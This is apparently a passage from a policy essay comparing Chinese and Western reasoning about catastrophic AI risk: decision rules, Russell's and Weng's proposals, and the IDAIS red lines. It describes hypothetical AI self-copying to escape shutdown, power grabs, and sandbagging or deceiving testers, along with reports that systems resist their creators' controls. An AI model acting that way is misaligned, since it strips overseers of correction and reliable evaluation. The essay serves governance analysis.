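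The American argument about extinction intensified in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. More than a thousand people from nearly all of Silicon Valley's leading AI companies signed a statement supporting the idea. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", and notes that Chen's essay, published the day after Amodei's appeal, did not mention human extinction. In a later column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), she added that Beijing saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) contrasts an American debate about threats to humanity with a Chinese view of AI as powerful but governable.

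Some commentators read the American warnings as a bid for power. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, argued that all sides were manufacturing accounts of risk to define "safety" and dominate the industry's rules. Dong had made a similar argument a year earlier, though Zhou is harsher about motives. Amid such suspicion, a Chinese scientist who gave a high probability of extinction could seem to be siding with an American company.

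Other explanations appeal to culture, but they have less evidence behind them. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists on China and AI. Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter ChinaTalk, told him that science fiction read in childhood had deeply shaped the people building AI in the West, though Schneider called this "sort of a hot take". His example was Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, and he was talking about utopian stories, so even if he is right, the theory better explains American hopes than American fears.

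Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every new development into a story about AGI, while China's leaders evaluate the evidence without that conclusion in mind. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy, so his judgement is informed, but it concerns political leaders, not scientists. Thompson also quotes an essay by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. Qian links the difference to China's strong robotics manufacturing and shortage of advanced chips. Someone who expects slow progress through robots has less reason to talk about sudden extinction, so Qian's account offers a mechanism that Schneider's lacks, but it doesn't explain why a scientist who does fear extinction would choose a prohibition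 over a probability.

Unfamiliarity with Western ideas doesn't explain the choice well either. According to Logogram, Chinese AI researchers have read the science fiction and heard the predictions of doom, and many younger ones follow the discussion on X. Chinese officials have not dismissed the danger. The Straits Times reported that an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website said an official principle of preventing loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. According to Thorbecke, the latest safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

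Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, shares the dread but distrusts the Americans who voice it. In a blog post that spread widely in September 2026, he predicted that within a year AI would probably write the low-level code he specialises in as well as he does. He compared the race between companies to self-destruction and said he had no choice but to join it. He also said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) includes a translation of the post. Liu cut short a passage about communism because he worried about the censors, but he left in his fears about AI. He is only one engineer, but his complaint is about rivalry and power and has little to do with culture.

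The 2026 quarrel between Beijing and Anthropic over slowing down may discourage Chinese experts from adopting American language now, but it can't be why they originally chose red lines. Chinese scientists had already agreed on red lines in March 2024, two and a half years before the quarrel.

### Stuart Russell's case for behavioural red lines

Russell has spent the past decade working on how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. He explained his reasoning in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a US Senate forum in December 2023. He first argued that developers should have to show regulators, rigorously, that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants must.

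"Safe" is too general and ill-defined a requirement for an AI system that can do almost anything. Russell instead proposed requiring proof only that the system will not do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. A system that crossed one of these red lines would have to come off the market immediately, and its provider might have to pay a fine. For open-source models, the rule would apply to every copy, so each copy would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down.

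He put the idea more simply in Hong Kong in January 2025, as Gu (2025) reported in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*. He said general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that "you can't easily write down what it ...". But people can list the things they definitely don't want it to do.

Russell acknowledged that a system could stay within the red lines and still be dangerous in a way that nobody had listed, so he called them necessary but not sufficient for safety. He also expected that requiring developers to prove a model would never copy itself would force them to learn much more about predicting and controlling it.

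In the same statement, Russell described large language models as black boxes whose objectives nobody can determine. If he is right, no developer could supply the proof he wanted, even for defamation, and a strict regulator would have to keep every such model off the market. At a Senate hearing in July 2023, Russell said that developers might object that these behaviours are too hard to prevent, and answered, "This is no excuse," according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. A regulator who settled for good test results instead of proof would let more models through, but would again have to judge how much remaining risk to accept.

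Russell's argument does not require an estimate of the chance of extinction. His December statement says that AGI could cause extinction but doesn't say how likely that is. He also wrote to the US Senate that it is far better to prepare now and find there was time to spare than to prepare too late. Xi could have explained bottom-line thinking in much the same words, though Russell didn't need party vocabulary to reach that view.

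### Was the idea imported?

The order of events makes it unlikely that the idea of red lines for AI began only in China.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | The Chinese science ministry's expert committee calls for AI to remain always under human control |
| July 2023 | Russell asks US senators for basic safety requirements, with removal from the market for breaches |
| October 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists hold the first IDAIS meeting |
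| December 2023 | Russell proposes "red lines" by name, including one against self-replication |
| January 2024 | Premier Li Qiang speaks of red lines for AI at Davos |
| March 2024 | IDAIS scientists agree on a list of red lines in Beijing |

Russell's proposal to senators, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, came in July 2023, before the first IDAIS meeting. The Future of Life Institute, the American group that organised the pause letter, also asked for "clear red lines about what risks are intolerable under any circumstances" in a statement on the same hearing. The list that the scientists agreed in Beijing includes three dangers Russell had raised with senators: self-replication, breaking into computers and help with biological weapons.

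Russell, one of the main Western advocates of red lines, describes them as joint work, which suggests that Chinese scientists did more than sign a Western idea. Gu reports that Russell told reporters in Hong Kong that the red lines were "a result of those discussions", meaning the dialogues between Chinese and Western researchers. His earlier testimony shows that the dialogues did not produce the whole approach, so he may have meant the agreed list. He may also have been giving his Chinese colleagues generous credit in front of a Hong Kong audience.

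Chinese officials had already used red lines in other fields for years, and the country's expert committee had called for permanent human control of AI two years before the first dialogue. The two sides most likely arrived at the idea of fixed limits separately, with Western researchers contributing much of the detail about which behaviours to forbid. The public documents do not show who proposed each item, though the minutes of the meetings might.

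Russell defends prohibitions with reasons that apply in every country, which weakens any explanation that treats them as a product of Chinese politics or culture. Such explanations may still help show why a Chinese scientist would support red lines without also giving a probability of extinction, even though the two are compatible. Official vocabulary and distrust of American companies could each make a Chinese scientist less willing to give a probability, but so far outsiders have suggested these motives and the scientists have not confirmed them.

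## How do worst-case, prohibition and probability reasoning lead to different decisions?

Two people can agree that AI might cause a catastrophe and still disagree about what to do first, because they use different rules to turn the same beliefs into decisions. Decision theorists have strict versions of the rules behind p(doom) estimates, bottom-line thinking and red lines. Hardly anyone follows the strict versions exactly, but they make it easier to see where the three approaches lead to different decisions.

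### The rules

Suppose a government must choose an action a without knowing which of several possible states of the world s will occur. Each combination of action and state brings a loss L(a, s), and each state has a probability p(s).

To minimise expected loss, the government multiplies each action's loss in each state by that state's probability, adds up the results (Σ p(s) × L(a, s)), and chooses the action with the smallest total. A p(doom) estimate is one of the inputs to this calculation.

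Under minimax, the government ignores the probabilities and chooses the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. Formally, it chooses a to minimise the maximum of L(a, s) over all s. Philosophers usually count gains instead of losses and call the same rule maximin. Minimax is the formal rule closest to bottom-line thinking, although Xi also tells officials to strive for the best result, which is not part of minimax.

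Red lines work as hard constraints. The government draws up a list, F, of forbidden actions and chooses the action a outside F that has the greatest benefit, U(a). No benefit is large enough to justify an action on the list, but the government still compares all other actions by their benefits.

Constraints of this kind also appear outside China. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), from the US company Anthropic, asks Claude models to weigh many considerations but names a few things they should never do. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) puts prohibitions ahead of a model's performance or usefulness and describes how software might enforce them. If a monitor flags a proposed action as a serious breach, the system must not carry it out and must move to a safe state within a fixed maximum time. A constraint covers only what its drafters thought to list, so Shany (2026),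 in *Evaluating the New Constitution*, asks what could go wrong when Anthropic's document does not name human rights explicitly.

### One example, three answers

A hypothetical government can remove only one of two risks this year. Risk A, which might be a wave of AI-assisted fraud, is nearly certain and would cause 100 units of harm. Risk B, which might be an AI system that copies itself across the internet and that nobody can shut down, would cause 1,000,000 units of harm. Experts put the probability of B between 0.001 and 5 per cent and can't narrow it further.

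| Probability of B | Expected loss from B | Remove first, by expected loss | Remove first, by minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | A | B |
| 0.01% | 100 | Either | B |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | B | B |
| 5% | 50,000 | B | B |

The expected losses from A and B are equal at a probability of 0.01 per cent, where their ranking flips. Minimax puts B first whatever the probability, because the worst possible loss is 100 units if the government removes B and 1,000,000 if it removes A.

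A government that relies on a constraint would ban building or releasing self-copying systems and then spend its money on fighting fraud. The ban does not imply that B ranks above A, and it would be the same if B did 500 units of harm. It also would not help the government decide how much to spend on containing a system that someone abroad had already released.

The table understates the weight that expected-loss reasoning usually gives to catastrophe. Suppose an official is 99.8 per cent sure that the lowest estimate of B's probability is right and gives the remaining 0.2 per cent to the highest. The expected loss from B is then about 110 units, so even this official should deal with B first. Only someone almost certain that the probability is near the bottom of the range would start with A.

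Minimizing expected loss can require great sacrifices when the stakes are large enough. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who would give up a substantial share of society's consumption to avoid a long-run extinction risk that seems almost negligible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats this as a problem, because outcomes with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes can dominate every decision.

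The two rules differ more sharply over how much loss to accept in order to remove B. By expected loss, the limit is between 10 and 50,000 units, depending on the probability. By minimax, it is 1,000,000 units, even if the chance of B is one in a billion and the expected loss is a thousandth of a unit.

### Weng Chunlu's design for AI safety

Xi made bottom-line thinking compulsory vocabulary in 2019 at the Central Party School. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student there, has since made a detailed attempt to apply it to AI. *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (Weng, 2025), published in *China Soft Science*, sets out how to prevent what he calls a "Chernobyl disaster" in AI. It is a scholar's proposal that does not commit the party, and it contains no experiments or costings.

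He chose Chernobyl because he sees nuclear power and AI as achievements of modernisation that can also halt it. An AI disaster could be a black swan, such as a fatal medical error that nobody can trace, or a grey rhino, such as racial bias in face recognition, which people saw early and got used to. Both kinds are worse because people and AI systems reach conclusions in such different ways that neither can fully follow the other, and because automated decisions can be impossible to reverse. A self-driving car, for example, may identify a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second, leaving nobody time to correct a faulty sensor.

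According to Weng, governments normally control risk in two stages, process and outcome. They watch a risk develop and decide whether to step in, then choose measures to suit the harm they expect. He thinks this gives too little attention to who or what created the risk, and wrongly treats the harm as the end point. So he adds a stage at each end, making the sequence agent, process, outcome and process again.

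He sets a requirement for each link in the sequence. He wants transparency between agent and process, through outside audits of algorithms, systems that display what they are about to do and why, and records that follow data from collection to deletion. He wants prevention between process and outcome. Between the outcome and the process that follows it, he wants to stop harm from passing to later generations. Here he invokes the philosopher Hans Jonas's absolute prohibition on endangering later generations' living conditions, but he applies it to electricity use, misuse of biometric data and the loss of human skills as well as to disasters.

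The part on prevention comes closest to the decision rules, and it has three elements: safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy.

Weng defines a safety threshold as the last point in a system's development at which people can still control its risks. He argues that a fixed threshold will either hold the technology back unnecessarily or stop protecting people when conditions change. He says designers must accept that ultimate safety is an illusion, and he wants a "breathing" boundary that engineers would keep adjusting using data on the system's internal state, its surroundings and past incidents. They would have to justify each change to outside reviewers, show users the current safety level, and compensate them if an adjustment made the service worse.

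In Weng's worst case, AI escapes human control, and values, technology and social order collapse together. He says planners must treat such scenarios as threats that are certain to happen rather than as statistically unlikely events, and must assume that the system keeps getting more dangerous after it crosses the threshold. In the worked example, treating the threat as certain means setting the probability of B at 100 per cent, which gives the same answer as minimax.

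His safeguards include monitoring a system's reasoning as well as its output, an ethics check that the system cannot bypass, and a physical cut-off like a circuit breaker. Any region that detected an extreme risk could freeze particular functions in similar systems worldwide until assessors had cleared them. Developers would be liable for life. Operators of robots would pay a deposit proportional to the maximum destruction the machine could cause, so the deposit for B would be 10,000 times the deposit for A, however unlikely B was.

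Weng uses "redundancy" to mean several different safeguards, not several copies of one. He compares this to a climber carrying ropes made of different materials. A city that runs its services with the latest AI would keep a basic offline version to maintain water and power. For each point of danger, developers would have to offer at least three technically distinct solutions, and outside testers would choose the best combination. Different safeguards are less likely to all fail at once. If three safeguards each fail 1 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times, but if they share the same flaw, all three may fail together once in a hundred.

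Weng's moving threshold is hard to reconcile with the uncrossable bottom line he demands for the worst case. He says the threshold should balance safety against efficiency, but a bottom line is supposed to rule out that kind of trade-off. The two would be compatible if the threshold were a yellow line, with the cut-offs and freezes guarding a red line behind it, but he doesn't make that distinction. He also allocates safeguards by risk level, so a surgical robot needs more backup than a medical chatbot, and he never explains how to grade risks without considering how likely they are.

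Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warn that simple analogies between AI and nuclear technology hide real differences in how AI works and affects the world. They mainly object to copying global nuclear controls, so their criticism only partly applies to Weng, who uses Chernobyl to illustrate an accident.

A bigger difficulty is that the nuclear industry helped to invent the probability calculations that Weng sets aside. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which American analysts broke a reactor disaster into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. But the paper also gives Weng some support, because it says this method works best when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail, and that nobody can do so for an AI system with open-ended uses.

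### Can a worst-case rule forbid everything?

Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades over whether worst-case rules exclude every option, usually when discussing the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong form of the principle "literally paralyzing", because doing nothing also creates risks. Suppose the AI that a government wants to ban could prevent a pandemic that would cause a loss of 1,000,000 units. Banning it and allowing it then have equally bad worst cases, so minimax doesn't favor either option.

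Defenders reply by limiting when the rule applies. The political philosopher John Rawls thought it reasonable for people to focus on the worst outcome if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and could hardly accept the worst result. Stephen Gardiner built a narrower precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose the second option if they had no idea of the odds.

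Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic. According to Hopster, a philosopher who works on climate uncertainty, all scholars of the principle seem to agree that far-fetched threats don't count. But deciding what is far-fetched already takes some judgement about likelihood.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, applies these ideas to AI. He takes seriously the possibility that nobody can put a probability on an AI catastrophe, but doubts that Rawls's condition about gains holds, because eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary benefits in money, health and safety. If it did hold, the rule would be close to trivial, since anyone would pay a dollar to avoid a possible catastrophe. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would give up by guarding against it. People can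 often answer both without knowing the odds.

This approach favours narrow red lines, such as a ban on self-copying. People give up less under these than under a ban on all advanced AI, so they come closer to meeting Gardiner's conditions. By the same test, Weng's offline water system is easy to justify and his worldwide freeze is much harder.

Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for people with an unlimited dislike of risk. Sunstein answers that the objection assumes probabilities that are missing. He concedes that it is stronger when people know the probability lies within some range, as they do with Risk B. In that case he recommends a break-even calculation, in which the government works out the probability at which its choice would change. For Risk B that is 0.01 per cent, and the experts only have to say whether they think the probability is higher than that.

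Weng's advice to treat the worst case as certain has a Western precedent. In a 1983 passage on nuclear power that Sunstein quotes, the philosopher Jon Elster argued that people who cannot know the odds should act as though the worst possible outcome were certain. But Elster applied this only where the alternatives have equally good best outcomes, a condition missing from Weng's paper. A worst-case argument therefore depends on a fair account of the alternatives, and Sunstein notes that Elster's own case has dated badly, partly because he dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options".

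*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for pessimism. Under ambiguity aversion, people who can't give exact probabilities decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Under risk avoidance, people give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds. Weng seems to rely on both. He says human ability to predict AI is fundamentally limited, which is a reason for ambiguity aversion. But he also tells planners not to regard the worst case as improbable, which would apply even if they had good statistics. The difference matters because an ambiguity-averse government should eventually relax if better evidence shows the odds are low.

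*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that scientists' disagreement about AI's threat to humanity could, in theory, bring AI under the precautionary principle in international law. The paper also says that opponents of regulation cite the same disagreement as a reason not to act.

### Choosing between catastrophes

Minimax is little use for choosing between two dangers that could each kill everyone. Suppose an engineered virus has a 5 per cent chance of doing so and a runaway AI system has a 0.001 per cent chance, and the government can stop only one. Whichever it stops, the other could still kill everyone, so the two choices are equal under minimax even though the expected loss from the virus is 5,000 times as large.

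*Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, has a similar problem. It grades a risk by the proportion of humanity it affects, how badly it harms those people, and how long recovery would take, but not by how likely it is. Existential risks score the maximum on all three measures, so the scheme separates them from lesser risks but can't rank them against each other.

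Someone who favours prohibitions can reply that they often don't need to be ranked. A developer can refrain from both building a self-copying system and helping to make a virus. This is an advantage over minimax for people deciding what they themselves will do. It is less helpful to a regulator with twenty inspectors and two hundred companies, who has to decide where to send the inspectors first.

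### How probability comes back

Showing that a system will respect a prohibition involves probabilities, even if the prohibition itself seems not to. Zeng, Guan and colleagues base red lines on a presumption of distrust and want them to hold even if an AI system's internal safeguards fail. Yet to stop a disaster at its source, they recommend removing events that are "highly likely" to cause a failure.

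Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who supports an absolute ban has three ways of dealing with risk. They can forbid every action that has any chance of breaking the ban, which rules out almost everything. They can forbid only actions that are certain to break it, which rules out almost nothing. Or they can forbid actions whose chance of breaking it is above a set threshold.

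Engineers already work with thresholds of this kind and call them chance constraints. The method goes back to a 1959 paper by Charnes and Cooper, and *A generalisation of the chance-constrained Charnes-Cooper approach* (2025) extends their approach. For a red line, the rule is to maximise U(a) provided that P(a crosses the line) ≤ ε. Here ε is the tolerance, or "violation probability" in *Chance constrained optimization of energy intensive production as beneficial power units* (2025), which applies the method to industrial electricity use. If a regulator accepts that a system will "almost certainly" stay within a red line, ε is the highest probability of crossing it that the regulator will tolerate.

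Suppose Risk B comes from one company's system and the regulator sets the limit ε at 0.01 per cent. Expert estimates run from 0.001 to 5 per cent, on both sides of the limit. If the company has to show that its system is within the limit, it fails, because the true figure could be 5 per cent. If the regulator has to show that the system is over the limit, the company can release it, because the true figure could be 0.001 per cent. The outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, so Russell's demand that developers prove safety to regulators matters at least as much as his list of red lines.

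To be 95 per cent confident that something happens in fewer than 0.01 per cent of trials, a tester needs to run about 30,000 trials in a row without seeing it. That may be feasible for a single behaviour, such as self-copying in a sealed laboratory, but nobody can test a worldwide loss of control this way.

Small permitted risks also add up. If twenty systems each have a 0.009 per cent chance of crossing the line, each is within the limit. But if their failures are independent, the chance that at least one crosses is about 0.18 per cent, eighteen times the limit. Huemer regards this as a paradox for absolute bans, because actions that are permissible individually are impermissible together.

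Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, agrees that the paradox defeats bans that judge each action only by its own risk, but argues that other kinds can survive. A constraint might forbid any action that does not minimise a particular wrong. For AI, this would mean choosing the available system least likely to cross the line, so someone would still have to compare likelihoods. A more practical answer is to set one tolerance for all twenty systems combined. Each system would then get a limit of 0.0005 per cent, and testers would need about 600,000 clean trials per system.

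Russell, who wants red lines, has also proposed an acceptable probability of extinction. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he started from an acceptable chance of nuclear meltdown of one in ten million a year and reasoned that the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He said present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a current risk of very roughly 0.1 per cent. The same article quotes much higher figures of 10 and 25 per cent from the heads of Google and Anthropic, although these were for catastrophic harm more broadly.

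Most published red lines have no such number. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, say existing thresholds are largely qualitative. They want measurable probabilities, because a phrase like "meaningful uplift" for someone making a biological weapon identifies the right danger but is too vague to enforce consistently. However, some researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said that the more exactly someone defines a red line, for instance as a score on a particular test, the less closely it matches the danger it was meant to capture. One former employee of a leading AI company nonetheless called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

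Jackson and colleagues also describe a proposal by Touzet and others to combine the two approaches, with firm guarantees against a few unacceptable events and probability estimates for everything else. Engineers can sometimes guarantee that a simple machine won't cause a particular harm by leaving out the part that would cause it. They can't yet guarantee how a large language model will behave, so for now even the rules against unacceptable events would have to allow some probability of failure.

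## Which behaviours did the scientists say AI must never show?

The best-known list of red lines for AI has five items. An AI system must not copy or improve itself without permission, seek power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or mislead the people who check it. Chinese and foreign scientists agreed on the list in Beijing in March 2024, at the second IDAIS meeting. How much each item forbids depends largely on a few qualifying words, such as "unduly" and "substantially".

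### The meeting in Beijing

Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Stuart Russell and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from Russell's research centre, the participants called for policies to prevent "unacceptable risks" from advanced AI.

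The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the Beijing meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on 10 and 11 March 2024. The series' website, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists 24 signatories, 13 of them from China. They include Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also signed. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic signed, although Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next two statements.

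The signatories wrote that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", but gave no probability. Hinton signed, and nine months later he gave BBC radio his own estimate of the probability, so he evidently saw no conflict between supporting a prohibition and giving a number.

On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers did not name the officials and had an interest in reporting a warm reception.

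### The five red lines

The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is autonomous replication and self-improvement. No system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and the ban extends to creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability. Under this rule, an engineer may set up a second server and tell a model to install a backup of itself there, but an agent that learns its owner is about to shut it down may not rent a server and copy itself there. Because the rule requires both approval and assistance, its wording also forbids a system from getting permission and then doing all the work itself, though the signatories may not have intended this.

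The scientists' red line on power-seeking is that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". An agent that manages a warehouse could reasonably ask for access to the stock records. If it also gave itself control of the company's bank account, most people would call that undue. A trading system that makes its owner very rich and ends up handling a large share of a market is much harder to judge. The signatories did not define "unduly", so a regulator would have to decide what each system needs for its job.

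Under the weapons line, AI systems should not "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. A model that corrects the mistakes in an amateur's plan for a more contagious virus crosses this line, while one that explains how vaccines work does not, because students can find that information in a textbook. Cases in between depend on the user, since the same advice may be worthless to a virologist and decisive for a beginner. They also depend on what people could do without AI, which the signatories left open.

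The two conventions ban developing, producing and stockpiling biological and chemical weapons, so the weapons red line presumably also covers helping someone make a weapon from an existing design. The clause cites no equivalent convention for nuclear weapons. Read literally, it forbids helping someone design a warhead but not helping them enrich uranium. This looks like a drafting accident, since the organisers' summary refers to "building" weapons of mass destruction.

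For cyberattacks, the scientists ruled out any system that could "autonomously execute" an attack causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". An agent that finds its own way into a hospital's network and shuts it down would cross this line. If a criminal instead gets a chatbot to write malicious code, then chooses a hospital and launches the attack himself, the harm may be just as great, but the chatbot has not acted autonomously. The scientists set no figure for "serious" losses.

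Under the red line on deception, no AI system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to ..." how likely or able it is to cross one of the other lines. This rule is narrower than its one-word title, so a chatbot that flatters its users or invents a quotation does not cross it. A model that can design a pathogen but gives wrong answers whenever it recognises a test would cross it. Doing this in one test out of a hundred would hardly count as "consistently".

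| Red line | Limiting words | What it forbids | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | "explicit human approval and assistance" | An ability | AI |
| Power-seeking | "unduly" | An act | AI |
| Weapons assistance | "substantially" | An effect on what people can do | People, with help from AI |
| Cyberattacks | "autonomously"; "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | An ability | AI, possibly on a person's orders |
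| Deception | "consistently" | An ability | AI |

Only weapons assistance is plainly about people using AI to do harm. Cyberattacks are harder to classify. In their summary, the organisers group them with weapons as something AI enables, but the word "autonomously" suggests that the system acts by itself. A person could still order an attack that the AI then carries out alone. Developers can reduce misuse by checking who their customers are and refusing dangerous requests, but neither step restrains a system that acts without being asked.

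Russell calls such rules behavioural red lines, yet three of the five forbid an ability. A system that could copy itself without help would break the replication line even if it had never tried to. This is stricter than a rule about conduct, and it lets testers look for the ability in a laboratory before release instead of waiting for the system to misbehave in public. However, what a system can do depends on where it runs. The same model may be able to copy itself from a laptop with an internet connection but not from a sealed server, so a regulator would need to know where people will run it.

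### Why deception is on the list

Although a model does no direct harm by misleading its testers, the red line against deception is needed to enforce the other four, because regulators must know what a system can do.

Suppose 10 out of 100 models can copy themselves, and a test normally catches nine of the ten. The regulator blocks those nine, so only one of the 91 models that pass is dangerous, or about 1 per cent. If all ten can hide the ability, all 100 models pass and 10 per cent of them are dangerous, the same as before the test. The regulator has learned nothing and may be worse off, because people now trust the models that passed.

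Under this wording, the system only has to "cause" a misunderstanding, not intend one, so a model might cross the line because its abilities are so uneven that testers regularly underrate it. Regulators therefore don't have to argue about whether a machine can lie.

The deception line covers only misunderstandings about the "preceding" lines, so nothing on the list forbids a model from misleading people about its ability to deceive. A model good enough to hide its knowledge of pathogens might also hide that ability. Testers would need evidence that the model can't easily control, such as records of its internal activity while it answers.

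### Enforcement

In Beijing, the scientists asked governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above set levels of computing power or capability. National regulators would then adopt matching requirements, which an international audit would check. A country whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. In the longer run, multilateral institutions would govern the development of AGI.

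Cutting off market access would put pressure on a company that wants to sell abroad, but it would do much less to restrain a system that an army builds for itself or that a company uses only internally. The plan also depends on an international auditor that the signatories did not describe in any detail.

The scientists said developers should have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines, through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". This standard is easier to meet than the proof Russell had asked for in Washington, because it accepts good test results. The scientists also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

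### Venice, Shanghai and London

The signatories called their list "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it at later meetings. At the next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, they added no new prohibitions and worked on how to enforce the existing ones. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) would require developers to show national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those" agreed in Beijing.

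The main addition was a set of early-warning thresholds for a model's abilities, which Chinese experts usually call yellow lines. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or released it. The scientists said testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, so passing the tests is not enough for the most capable systems. They also wanted monitoring after release, and automatic checks that shut a model down if someone runs it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

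Six months after the Beijing meeting, many of the people who had listed absolute prohibitions there asked for quantitative evidence that an AI system would comply with them.

Deception became the main subject at the fourth meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. The signatories declared that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier IDAIS statements had mostly described such risks as future ones.

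That comes close to saying, but does not say, that existing models had crossed the deception line. Under the Beijing wording, a system crosses that line only if it "consistently" misleads its designers or regulators, while the evidence in Shanghai consisted of examples and case studies. A model may try to evade its makers' controls without managing to deceive them for long.

The Shanghai signatories called on developers to test models thoroughly before release and monitor them afterwards, on researchers to work on systems that are safe by design, and on governments to agree on "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. "Verifiable" was an important addition because a word like "unduly", though tolerable in a statement of principle, would be hard for one government to use to check whether another is keeping a promise.

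The signatories had also changed. Two people from CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, signed in Shanghai, though nobody from it had signed in Beijing or Venice. Zeng Yi signed the first three statements but not the Shanghai one. This is weak evidence that he disagreed, since he may not have attended.

The declaration from the fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, focuses instead on criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The full text, which Tsinghua AIR published in both languages, does not use the term "red line" and mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". According to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories again included Yao, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Russell.

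The London signatories accepted that some AI systems can already do part of what the Beijing list said they must never be able to do. They wrote that frontier models can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and can carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks. They thought some damage was now likely, but that urgent action could keep it below the scale of a whole society. They wanted governments and developers to set capability thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write these into a legal compact.

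They also shifted attention to who may use a dangerous system. Trusted defenders would get early access to models that are good at finding flaws, so they could fix the flaws first. Only vetted users, such as researchers at approved institutions, would have access to the riskiest biological capabilities until broader defences improve. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the Beijing list, which would bar a system capable of serious autonomous attacks even if its only user were a bank checking its own defences. The London approach is much less like a red line, but it is more practical because attackers and defenders use the same skill.

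The signatories cited controlled studies in which AI gave "substantial virology uplift" in writing laboratory protocols, compared with internet access alone. They were now describing existing systems in the language of the Beijing line on weapons, which is limited by the word "substantially". They did not say that any model had crossed that line, and a protocol is only part of a weapon.

### Zeng Yi's criticism

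One of the more detailed criticisms of the Beijing list came from one of its signatories. In their paper on red lines and existential risk, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the list was a first step but call it "somewhat ad hoc" because it lacks a theory of why these five items belong on it and others don't.

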